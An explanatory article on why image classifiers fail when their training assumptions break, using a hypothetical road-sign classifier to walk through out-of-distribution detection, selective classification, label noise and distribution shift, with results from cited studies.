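# How violated training assumptions make image classifiers fragile, and how well the remedies work

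## What a trained image classifier assumes about its data

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one class from a fixed list. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a builder collects example images, has someone label each with its correct class, and runs an optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly agree with the labels. The network can learn to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign this way without anyone writing down a rule. People then use the trained network on unlabelled images.

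How well that last step works depends on assumptions that the optimisation never checks, such as that the new images resemble the training images and that the labels are correct. Each assumption enters the training calculation at a specific point.

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants a classifier that recognizes road signs on the road. She has 20,000 photographs of signs in ten classes. All were taken with one camera in dry daylight, and each has one label from one person.

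### How training works

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, $x$. Most of the network turns that grid into a much shorter list of numbers, the features $\phi(x)$, and a final layer turns the features into one score per class. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write this last step in the standard way as $z(x) = W\phi(x) + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are weights and the scores $z$ are called logits. The main network in their experiments has 768 features.

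Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{z_j(x)}}$$

$k$ is the number of classes, ten for the road signs. The classifier answers with the class that has the highest probability, and people commonly read that probability as its confidence. Suppose "stop" gets a logit of 5 and the other nine classes get 0. Softmax then gives "stop" a probability of about 0.94 and each of the others about 0.006.

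Training also needs a number for how bad an output is, the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. If the label in the example is "stop", the loss is 0.06. If the label is "give way", the loss is 5.06, more than eighty times as much. The average over all $n$ training examples is the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

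Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_i$ for the $i$-th photograph and $y_i$ for its label. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing $\theta$ to make this average as small as possible. In practice, an optimiser takes a small batch of photographs, computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on them, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

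The builder does not really care about this average. She cares about the expected loss on the images the classifier will meet in use:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $P$ is the distribution that those images and their true classes come from. Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute $R$. That difficulty is the starting point of *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview of the field, and the way round it is to minimise the training average instead. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the average a proxy for the true risk, and *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) still presents the substitution as a basic principle.

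The law of large numbers justifies minimising the average training loss. If the training examples come independently from $P$, the average loss of any one fixed rule approaches its true risk as $n$ grows. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) draws from this only "some hope" that minimising the average leads to a good rule. That caution is right, because training chooses the rule using the same examples used to measure its loss. Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020), in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, give the example of nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the most similar training image. It commonly classifies every training image correctly but performs poorly on new ones, a problem called overfitting.

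Many builders now take a large network that someone else has already trained on a huge collection of images and fit only the final layer, $W$ and $b$, to their own labels. *DINOv3* (2025) presents one such network and evaluates it this way. These builders still minimise an average loss over their own labelled photographs, so they make the same assumptions.

### Three assumptions and four conditions

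Zhang and colleagues organise their review around three assumptions that most pattern recognition makes without stating them.

Under the closed-world assumption, every image, in training and in use, belongs to one of the $k$ classes. The softmax builds in this assumption because its denominator sums over only those classes, so their probabilities always add up to one. If a classifier for ten road signs is given an image of an advertising board, it still divides all the probability among the ten signs. The review gives the example of a flawless digit recogniser that labels a picture of an apple as a 6 with high confidence.

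The i.i.d. assumption (independent and identically distributed) has two parts. Independence allows the loss to be a plain sum with one term per photograph. Twenty frames of the same sign from a passing car add twenty to $n$, though they carry little more information than one frame. Identical distribution allows an average over the training photographs to stand for an expectation over $P$. If the photographs were taken in dry daylight and the classifier is used on a wet road, training has minimised the average loss for the wrong conditions.

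The clean and big data assumption concerns the labels $y_i$ and the number of photographs $n$. The sum gives a wrong label the same weight as a right one. Once the network has otherwise learned the class, a wrong label also produces a far larger loss, as the "give way" label did above, so training pushes the network strongly towards fitting it. $n$ must be large enough for the photographs to cover the ways in which signs of the same class differ.

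*Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications*, a doctoral thesis by Bakhshi Germi (2024), starts from the dataset instead. It describes a perfect training set as complete (with samples from the defined space of inputs and outputs), adequate (with the same distribution as the data the classifier will meet in use), ample (with enough samples) and clean (with correct labels and noise-free samples). The thesis treats too few samples and bad labels as a single safety concern. It also includes an ill-matched architecture, which Zhang and colleagues do not list among their assumptions. This means the wrong kind of network or the wrong hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training). In the formula, these choices affect which functions $p_\theta$ can represent and how the optimiser searches among them.

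| Place in the formula | Zhang and colleagues | Bakhshi Germi | Fault when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax sum over $k$ classes | Closed world | Complete | Confident wrong answers on images from no known class |
| One separate term per example | I.i.d.: independence | No counterpart | Overfitting to scenes that recur; less real evidence than $n$ suggests |
| Training average in place of $R$ | I.i.d.: identical distribution | Adequate | Lower accuracy when conditions of use differ |
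| Labels $y_i$ | Clean data | Clean | Memorisation of wrong labels, poor generalisation |
| Number of examples $n$ | Big data | Ample | Overfitting; errors on variations absent from training |
| Choice of $p_\theta$ and search for $\theta$ | No counterpart | Well-matched architecture | Overfitting, training that diverges, overconfidence |

The closed-world assumption matches dataset completeness less closely than a table suggests. The assumption covers everything the classifier will ever receive, while completeness describes only the dataset. A dataset can be complete for ten traffic signs in a country that has hundreds.

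*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) uses "closed-world assumption" as another name for the i.i.d. assumption. This is partly reasonable, since an image from an unknown class cannot have come from the training distribution either. But the two failures call for different responses, because a stop sign under snow still belongs to one of the ten classes and an advertising board does not.

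Adversarial examples, images altered slightly and deliberately to make the classifier err, fit the schemes worst. Zhang and colleagues put them under the closed-world assumption as "unknown knowns", while Bakhshi Germi puts them under incomplete data as "unknown unknowns". Neither category fits well, because risk is an average and adversarial examples are found by searching for the worst case. A classifier can therefore have a very low true risk even if almost every image it gets right is close to one it gets wrong.

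### Robustness and the four ways to test it

Zhang and colleagues call a system robust if it keeps its performance when the training assumptions stop holding. This definition covers both a classifier that copes with fog and a training method that copes with wrong labels. Ben Braiek and Khomh restrict the word to changes in the input, and they require the builder to specify the range of changes and a tolerance, the level below which performance may not fall. On this view, a claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete without both. The claim that it stays above 95% accuracy in rain can be tested because it includes both.

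One simple score in their survey is the accuracy under the change divided by the accuracy without it, so 1 means no loss. This score is easy to compute but can miss some failures. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* that a classifier may still give the correct answer for a changed image while its confidence falls below the threshold at which a system accepts answers. The system then rejects an image it used to handle, even though accuracy stays the same.

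Four kinds of test matter for the road-sign classifier. In the first, the tester supplies images from unknown classes, such as other signs, advertising boards and bare poles. Accuracy is meaningless for these images because no answer is correct. The tester instead measures how well a score, such as the classifier's confidence, separates them from images of the ten known classes, so that the system can withhold its answer on them.

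In a natural shift, the classes stay the same but the circumstances change. Ben Braiek and Khomh again use traffic signs as their example, comparing photographs from a region where it rarely snows with photographs of the same signs in heavy snow. Researchers have assembled several such test sets for ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday photographs in a thousand classes, and *DINOv3* describes what each is for. ImageNet-V2 provides alternative images to check for overfitting to the original test photographs. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain stylised and drawn versions of the classes, and ImageNet-A and ObjectNet contain deliberately difficult examples.

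Common corruptions are easier to produce, since software makes them from test images that already have labels. CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a small ten-class benchmark, has 19 kinds of corruption, including blur, sensor noise, fog, snow and compression, each at five strengths. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, uses it to test gradual, non-adversarial shifts, which it treats separately from changes of dataset and attacks.

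For adversarial examples, the tester fixes how large a change is allowed and then looks for a harmful one within that limit. The fast gradient sign method, an early and simple attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, adds to the image

$$\eta=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

where $J$ is the training loss and $\epsilon$ the size of the step. Training uses the gradient to change the weights so that the loss falls. The attack leaves the weights alone and changes every pixel a little so that the loss rises. Work that they cite found a perturbation one thousandth the magnitude of the image to be enough. The probability that some permitted change makes the classifier err is its adversarial risk. (ImageNet-A, whose images often go by the name "natural adversarial examples", belongs with the natural shifts. Nobody altered those photographs.)

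A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. Wei and colleagues tested whether software corruption predicts camera failures across 44 classifiers. They ranked images by how much probability each classifier still gave the true class after software corrupted the image, then checked which images failed when a camera re-photographed them from a screen or a print. Under mild conditions, the ranking helped predict failures. The worst-ranked fifth of the images contained 67% of the screen failures and 45% of the print failures, where a random fifth would contain 20%. Under the harshest print conditions, the ranking scored 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

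### Why a held-out test set does not show these faults

Standard practice is to keep part of the data out of training and report the classifier's accuracy on it. Suppose the road-sign builder holds back 2,000 photographs at random and the classifier gets 98% of them right. If the photographs are independent, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points either way. Holding back more photographs would shrink that margin, but she would still be estimating accuracy only on photographs from one camera in dry daylight.

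The held-out set does expose overfitting, because a network that has merely memorized its training photographs will do badly on the 2,000 it was not trained on. It often exposes poor training settings too. But it contains no images of unknown classes and none taken in rain or with a second camera, so it cannot measure how well the classifier handles them. Its labels also come from the same process as the training labels, so if a labeller systematically confuses two signs, the test counts the same confusion in the classifier as correct.

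It also cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on the available data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows this with a toy task of separating pictures of stars and moons. Shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and the object's location are each enough to classify both the training set and the held-out set. People use shape, but a standard fully connected network learned to use location. Only a test set that breaks the link between location and class could have revealed this. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) adds that a feature can harm a model's predictions even when it never varies in training. A model trained only on images of black-haired people made less confident predictions for grey-haired people. When hair colour was correlated with gender in training and the correlation was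 reversed in the test, the model's predictions reversed too.

In *Fast and Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50, a standard network of moderate size, was trained on 500 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes. It scored 77.1% on validation images from the same source, 66.1% on ImageNet-V2, 30.8% on ImageNet-R, 21.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.3% on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A score is the least informative because those images were chosen for their difficulty, and sketches are a hard test for a network trained on a modest number of photographs. Larger pretrained networks do much better on tests like these, and *DINOv3* reports gains over its predecessor of 10 points on ImageNet-R and 13 on ObjectNet. The ImageNet-V2 result is the most worrying for a builder because those are ordinary photographs of the same classes, yet accuracy fell by 11 points, a drop that the validation score did not reveal.

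A random split can unintentionally leave a test set close to its training set. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of web photographs of data-centre hardware, all but 4 of the 9,761 scored test images come from websites that also supplied labelled training images. The paper states that the test set cannot measure performance on new websites. Few dataset builders count how many test images share a source with training images, though this takes only minutes if the files record where each image came from.

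Faults that testing misses can also go unnoticed in use. Many deployed systems automatically accept high-confidence predictions, and Shin and Kim note that confident errors are then accepted without being flagged.

### What the road-sign builder should write down

Before training, the builder can state her assumptions as claims about her own photographs, specific enough that someone could show them to be false. The assumptions below are ordered roughly from those she can settle by thinking about the job to those she can settle only by training and comparing several models.

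1. Every image the classifier receives will show exactly one of these ten signs. Real roads have many more kinds, so this is false unless something else filters the images first.
2. Images in use will come from the same model of camera, in dry daylight, and the ten signs will turn up about as often as they do in the 20,000 photographs. This one fails on the first wet evening.
3. No physical sign appears in more than one photograph, or, if it does, all its photographs are on the same side of the split between training and test.
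4. Only the sign itself separates the classes. If most of the stop signs happen to stand in front of the same hedge, the hedge would do just as well.
5. The single label on each photograph is right. With one labeller per image she has no disagreements to count, and she will not know the error rate until somebody relabels a sample.
6. There are enough photographs of each class, in each of the forms it takes. An even split would give 2,000 per class, but signs on real roads are nowhere near evenly distributed, so she should count them.
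7. The network, the loss and the training settings suit road signs. One routine setting mirrors photographs at random to create extra training examples. It is harmless for cats, and it turns "turn left" into "turn right" while keeping the old label.

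## Images from outside the training classes

The road-sign builder already knows that the first claim on her list is false, because on a real road her classifier will receive images that show none of its ten signs. She can decide what the system should do with those images before she trains anything.

### Why the classifier answers anyway

Suppose the camera photographs a sign from outside the ten classes, and the network gives one class a logit of 6 and the other nine a logit of 1 each. Softmax then gives the leading class

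$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+9e^{1}}=\frac{403.4}{403.4+24.5}\approx 0.94$$

The genuine stop sign in the previous section also got 0.94, from a logit of 5 against nine zeros. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the gap is 5 in both cases. So 0.94 means that one class fits much better than the other nine, but that class may still fit poorly.

Signs from outside the training classes can easily get logits like these. The final layer adds up features, and a round sign with a red border shares many features with a speed limit sign. The training set contained no images from these other classes, so no term in the loss pushed their logits down.

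Rejecting any image whose top probability is below a threshold, or whose top two probabilities are close together, works well when the image could be either of two known signs. It works much less well for unknown classes because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, it rejects only uncertain predictions, and a prediction on an unknown class may not be uncertain. They describe replacing softmax with one sigmoid per class, $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, and training each class against all the others. The ten probabilities then no longer have to add up to one, so they can all be low, and the system rejects the image when they are. This requires retraining the classifier, and the only negative examples for "stop" are still the other nine signs.

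### Collect it, reject it or learn it later

Bakhshi Germi points out that the space a builder defines for a task is always much smaller than the space around it. A sensible procedure is therefore to define the full set of inputs expected in use, list what the dataset lacks, and make a decision about each item. For the first step, a few hours of footage from the real camera is better than imagination. The builder might end up with this:

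| Missing from the 20,000 photographs | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other common signs that change how one should drive | Collect, as new classes | They are frequent, and a wrong answer is dangerous |
| Advertising boards, shop signs, backs of signs | Reject | Endless variety, and no answer would be useful |
| Temporary and newly introduced signs | Reject now, learn later | Too few examples today |

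Zhang and colleagues sort the same territory by what is known. "Known knowns" are the classes with training examples, where ordinary training applies. "Known unknowns" are outliers, which the system should reject. "Unknown unknowns" are unfamiliar images that form new classes of their own, and the system should eventually learn those. (Adversarial examples are the fourth case.)

For the middle row of the table, training an eleventh class called "other" on a few thousand assorted images helps with the kinds of image collected. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the outlier class is usually too complex to model. They cite an experiment on images that look like nothing to a person but get confident predictions. Retraining with those images as an extra class did not solve the problem, since the experimenters could produce a new batch that fooled the new network, even after many rounds.

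### Scores and how to compute them

Most remedies leave the trained classifier unchanged. They compute a score for each image that should be high for known classes and low for everything else, and withhold the classifier's answer when the score is below a threshold. This is called out-of-distribution detection. Open-set recognition is the whole task of classifying images from known classes and rejecting the rest.

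The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which the classifier already computes. However, this score is high for the unseen sign above, at 0.94.

Scores based on logits keep information that softmax throws away. One option is the largest logit. Another is the energy score, which in the form where higher means more familiar is

$$s(x)=\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{z_j(x)}$$

An image with one logit of 1 and nine of −4 would again get a softmax probability of 0.94, but its energy score would be 1.06, compared with 5.06 for the genuine stop sign, so a threshold of 3 would reject it. The score takes almost no computation, but it misses some unseen images. The unseen sign with a logit of 6 scores 6.06, higher than the real stop sign, and would pass.

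Feature-distance scores ignore the final layer and ask how far the image lies from the training images in feature space. For the Mahalanobis score, the builder runs her training photographs through the network, computes the mean feature vector $\mu_i$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and then scores a new image by its distance to the nearest mean:

$$s(x)=-\min_i\,(\phi(x)-\mu_i)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_i)$$

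The nearest-neighbour version skips the means and uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training image (here $k$ is a setting, not the number of classes). It must store every training image's features and search them for each new image. With 768 features per image, 20,000 photographs take up about 61 megabytes, which is manageable, but storing and searching the features of a billion images would be difficult. A more elaborate method, GRAM, records how features correlate at several depths of the network and flags images whose correlations fall outside the range found in training.

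### What a threshold costs

The builder needs only known images to set the threshold. She scores the 2,000 photographs she held back, sorts the scores and puts the threshold at the 100th lowest, so the detector accepts about 95% of known images. She cannot learn from those photographs how many unknown images it will also accept.

Suppose a detector accepts 30% of unknown images, meaning those from outside the training classes, and rejects 5% of known ones. If 20 of every 1,000 images are unknown, it rejects 14 of them and accepts 6. It also rejects 49 of the 980 known images, so more than three quarters of the 63 images it rejects are known. This may be acceptable if the car can simply wait for the next video frame, but not if a person has to review every rejected image, because the 49 known ones would add a lot of work.

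The counts also depend heavily on how common unknown images are. If half of the 1,000 images were unknown, which is quite possible on a road with hundreds of kinds of sign, the same detector would reject only 25 known images and accept 150 unknown ones.

Researchers report two summary numbers. The false positive rate at 95% is the share of unknown images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones, which is 30% in this example. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate is more informative for a builder who has to choose one threshold.

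### How well current detectors do

Current results vary so much with the test set that thirty per cent is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on each of many test sets, using a strong classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The table gives the best detector's result for some of these sets.

| Source of the unknown images | Number of images | Unknown images accepted |
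|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

Even these figures slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because they come from picking the best of 21 after seeing the results. Some of the older test sets understate it, because they contain stray images of known classes, and a detector that correctly accepts one is scored as wrong.

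The last row is the paper's own benchmark, and the way it was built explains the result. It started from 2,597 images in ImageNet's own validation set that a recent relabelling effort had not assigned to any of the thousand classes. Annotators examined each image and kept it only if they agreed on a specific true class outside the thousand. One example is a Denison barb, a small fish originally labelled "electric ray". Across eight classifiers, the best combination still accepted 64.4% of these images, and the best result for a plain ResNet-50 was 80.2%.

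These images had already fooled human labellers, so they are harder than those most systems will receive. But I don't expect the road-sign builder to get the 1.2% seen with the plant photographs either. Road signs share shapes, colours and borders by design, and the signs missing from her dataset closely resemble the ones in it.

Vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names, can also be used to detect unknown images. On their own, they did worse on this benchmark, accepting between 71.8% and 87.0% of the unknown images. Adding negative labels, which name things outside the known classes, improved the results. The score is then the share of the image's total similarity that falls on the known names. When a language model supplied the names of 20 close relatives of each known class as negative labels, the best system's false positive rate fell to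 about 51%. When the negative labels were the true names of the unknown objects, the rate fell to 6%.

For ImageNet, that last condition is a bound and not a usable detector, because nobody can list everything outside its classes. Road signs are an unusually favourable case because countries publish full lists of them. The builder could use her inventory of missing signs as negative labels if the model recognises the signs by name, which she would have to test.

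Choosing a detector from a published ranking is also risky. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, give good reason to doubt that a detector's benchmark performance will carry over to deployment, though *SABRE* (2026), a paper on selecting detectors under a budget, notes that people commonly assume it will. They ran 21 detectors on eight sets of unknown images, using 56 ResNet-50 models trained on the same images and differing only in training method. The kind of unknown image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of model and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the model or the detector did alone.

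A more accurate classifier did not reliably give better detection. Average AUROC rose as classifier accuracy increased to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly as more advanced training methods raised accuracy further. Several detectors that lead the usual rankings, such as SCALE and ReAct, depend on activation patterns that those methods alter. Krumpl and colleagues consider the top-ranked detectors reliable for a network with ordinary training, but for other networks they recommend either scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours or GRAM, or a test on the builder's own model.

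### Selective classification

A selective classifier abstains when its confidence is too low. This task is broader than detecting unknown classes, because the classifier should also abstain on images from known classes that it would misclassify, such as a blurred stop sign.

The thesis describes one, first published by Bakhshi Germi, Rahtu and Huttunen (2021), in *Selective Probabilistic Classifier Based on Hypothesis Testing*. Its network, a ResNet-18, has random weights: each run draws them afresh from learned distributions, so the same image gets slightly different class scores every time. The method runs the image $n$ times, computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each class's score, and takes the class with the highest mean as its candidate $M$. It then compares the candidate with every other class using a two-sample Z-test:

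$$Z_i=\frac{\mu_M-\mu_i}{\sqrt{(\sigma_M^2+\sigma_i^2)/n}}$$

The classifier answers if every $Z_i$ is above a threshold and otherwise rejects the image. For example, if "stop" averages 0.80 over 20 runs and the runner-up averages 0.15, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, $Z$ is about 10 and the classifier answers. If the averages are 0.45 and 0.40, $Z$ is about 0.8 and the classifier rejects the image.

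The experiments left some classes out of training and included them in the test. The omitted classes were automobiles and trucks for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and animals for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes from which the researchers cropped people, vehicles, animals and background. The baseline thresholded the maximum softmax probability. On undistorted images, AUROC rose from the baseline's 0.52 to 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.29 to 0.65 on COCO. Sixteen further tests also distorted the images with blur, noise, brightness changes or a black patch. The average gain over all eighteen tests was 0.15.

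I think this overstates the improvement. An AUROC of 0.29 would normally mean a detector much worse than guessing, but it is this low here because Bakhshi Germi and colleagues count only the part of the curve that a method can reach. Many wrong answers have a softmax probability of almost exactly 1, so no threshold can remove them without rejecting everything. The gain therefore largely measures how low each method can push its false positive rate. That is an advantage in a safety system, which may need a very low rate, but it does not show that the method ranks images better at thresholds both can reach. The experiments also did not include a logit score, which would have been a harder baseline to beat because logits are not capped at 1.

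The test's threshold only makes sense for a fixed number of runs, because $Z$ grows with the square root of $n$. With 2,000 runs, the 0.8 above would become 7.9, and the classifier would accept the same doubtful image. Each run also requires a full pass through the network.

More recently, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, altered the image instead of the weights. They applied six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or blur, and scored how stable the prediction was. Over 201 evaluations, this score detected the classifier's errors on clean images less well than the maximum softmax probability in every model family. For frozen convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times the compute. It did help when something had corrupted the confidence, above all on deliberately attacked images,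 where its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax. The study did not test random weights, but it shows that the maximum softmax probability, which needs no extra passes, can detect errors better than a method that needs them.

### Ensembles

For incomplete datasets, the thesis recommends an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks with different architectures, settings or subsets of the training data. The networks often disagree on unknown images. For example, if three of five networks call an unfamiliar sign "stop" with probability 0.94 and the other two call it "no entry" with the same probability, the average for "stop" is 0.57. A threshold of 0.8 then rejects the image, though any of the networks alone would have accepted it.

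Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as using one. The networks were also all trained on the same ten classes, so if the unfamiliar sign looks like a stop sign, they may all give the same wrong answer. The thesis suggests ensembles, but its experiments measure the selective classifier instead. Anyone who tries an ensemble should check that it works better than a feature-distance score on a single network, which takes much less computation.

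### Learning the new classes

Rejecting an unknown sign is a poor long-term solution if the sign appears every day. Open-world learning adds such signs as new classes, and Zhang and colleagues divide the process into three steps.

1. Detect unknown images and put them in a buffer.
2. Label the buffer. People can do this, possibly with software that picks the most informative images for them. Clustering can propose classes automatically by treating any large enough group as a new one, though it then has to work out how many groups there are.
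3. Update the classifier to include the new classes.

Errors in the first step carry over to the second. In the earlier example, the buffer received 63 images per 1,000, of which only 14 were unknown, so the people labelling it would spend most of their time on signs the classifier already covers. That work still has some value, because those are the known signs that look least typical. The 6 unknown images that the first step missed never reach the buffer.

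Updating is awkward for a softmax classifier. Training fits all the classes jointly, so adding an eleventh affects the other ten and requires retraining on all the data. A nearest-class-mean classifier avoids this. It represents each class by the average feature vector of its examples and assigns a new image to the closest average:

$$g_i(x)=-\lVert\phi(x)-\mu_i\rVert^2$$

To add a roadworks sign, the builder averages the features of its photographs and stores the result as one more vector, leaving the existing averages unchanged. Models that describe each class separately usually have lower accuracy, so many systems learn the features from all classes together and compute only the averages class by class. Bakhshi Germi adds that constant learning takes a lot of computing power and may produce a complicated model that works less well on the original classes. For a safety system, I think periodic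 updates with a full test before each release are better.

### Wrong labels weaken the detector too

Detectors rely on what the classifier learned, so errors in its training labels affect them too. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers they had trained on clean and wrongly labelled versions of several datasets. With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by over 5%.

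The 9% came from a majority vote among three crowd workers. Picking one worker's label at random, which is closer to the road-sign builder's situation, made 17% of the labels wrong. With these labels, the best AUROC for the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.91 to 0.85, and that for the Mahalanobis score fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Scores based on feature distances or statistics were the most robust overall. GRAM did very well on a ResNet-18 but was sometimes worse than chance on other architectures.

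The researchers traced much of the damage to known images that the classifier gets wrong. AUROC is an average over known images, so

$$\text{AUROC}=a\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy and the two terms compare correctly and wrongly classified known images with unknown ones. For the maximum softmax probability, the median of the second term was about 0.5, no better than a coin toss. If the first term is 0.92, a classifier with 95% accuracy gets 0.90 overall, and one with 75% accuracy gets 0.82. Training on wrong labels lowers $a$, and the detector suffers even if it is as good as before on images the classifier gets right.

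Krumpl and colleagues repeated this comparison on their 56 ImageNet models and found a milder version of the problem:

| Score | Correct known images against unknown | Wrongly classified known images against unknown | Correct against wrongly classified known images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

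GRAM separates unknown images from known ones equally well whether or not the classifier labels the known ones correctly, but it is useless for catching the classifier's mistakes. Softmax is better at catching those mistakes and worse at separating unknown images. A system that must handle both problems could reasonably use both scores, each with its own threshold, though it would then reject more good images.

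*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) found that combining existing detectors with training methods designed for wrong labels is not enough to repair detection, because those methods correct the predictions but leave the features distorted. Its alternative corrects the loss and also splits the features of each training batch into a part with a simple class structure and a remainder, which a penalty keeps small. Detection then uses distances to the cleaned features. The paper reports the clearest gains under heavy label noise, but the method requires retraining the network.

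*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods for training with wrong labels. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, two of the methods, PSSCL and RRL, had similar accuracy (96.4% and 95.9%) but very different AUROCs for detecting unknown images from a similar dataset (0.91 and 0.54). These results come from single runs, and the pattern did not hold on Food-101N, a set of food photographs with naturally occurring label errors, where RRL had both the highest accuracy and the best detection.

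The road-sign builder can guard against this with a small extra test set. If she photographs 200 signs from outside her ten classes and uses none of them for training or tuning, she can estimate the share of such signs that her detector accepts, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. She should repeat the measurement whenever she corrects labels or changes the training method, even if accuracy has gone up.

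## Conditions of use that differ from the training images

The road-sign builder's second claim was that images in use would come from the same model of camera, be taken in dry daylight, and show each of the ten signs about as often as her photographs did. When this claim is false, withholding an answer is a poor remedy, because the driver still has to stop at a stop sign in the rain. The classifier needs to identify signs correctly in conditions its training never covered.

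### Three kinds of distribution shift

The photographs and their labels come from a joint distribution, which can be factored in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of shift by the part that changes.

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ does not. Rain, dusk or a new camera changes the pixels in a photo of a road sign, but anyone who can make out the sign would still give it the same label.

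In label shift, $p(y)$ changes while each sign looks the same as before. This happens if the builder took her photographs in towns, where stop signs are common, and the car then drives mostly on motorways, where there are hardly any.

In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same picture has a different correct answer. A red ring around the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in France and 50 miles per hour, or about 80 kilometres per hour, in Britain. If the classes are speeds in kilometres per hour, a classifier trained in France will mislabel this sign in Britain even when the image is clear.

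Label shift is easy to correct if the builder knows how common each class is in use. She multiplies the classifier's probability for each class $y$ by $p_{\text{use}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$ and rescales the products to sum to one. Suppose a blurred sign gets 0.6 for "stop" and 0.4 for "no entry", and on the new roads stop signs are a fifth as common as in training while no-entry signs are equally common. The products are 0.12 and 0.40, which rescale to 0.23 and 0.77, so the answer changes to "no entry".

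Giving the classifier the country where an image was taken can correct the concept shift, which more images from France cannot do. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gives theoretical support for using such information about an image's origin. In a car, the satellite position would be enough to identify the country.

The kind of shift can matter more than its size. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. The generative models that produced the pictures assign an exact probability to every image, so the researchers could compute how far each change moved the distribution. Skewing the class proportions to as much as 70/20/10 left accuracy between 97.4% and 97.7%. Adding noise that moved the distribution by a comparable amount cut accuracy to about 77%.

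The contrast is probably smaller for road signs. An ideal classifier would get 99.8% of those synthetic pictures right, so almost none were ambiguous and the class proportions had little influence. Class proportions matter more for a distant, blurred sign like the one above.

### Why low training error gives no guarantee

Suppose a share $r$ of the images in use show rain and the training set contains none. Then

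$$\text{accuracy in use}=(1-r)\,a_{\text{dry}}+r\,a_{\text{rain}}$$

She can estimate only $a_{\text{dry}}$ from her dry held-out photographs. If $a_{\text{dry}}$ is 97% and $r$ is 0.4, accuracy in use could be anywhere from 58.2% to 98.2%.

If the training set did contain some rain, the builder could reweight it. Under covariate shift, the risk in use equals the training risk with each image's loss multiplied by

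$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

If 5% of training photographs show rain but 40% of those in use do, reweighting would count each rainy training photograph eight times (40/5) and each dry one about 0.63 times (60/95). If no training photographs show rain, there are no rainy ones to reweight.

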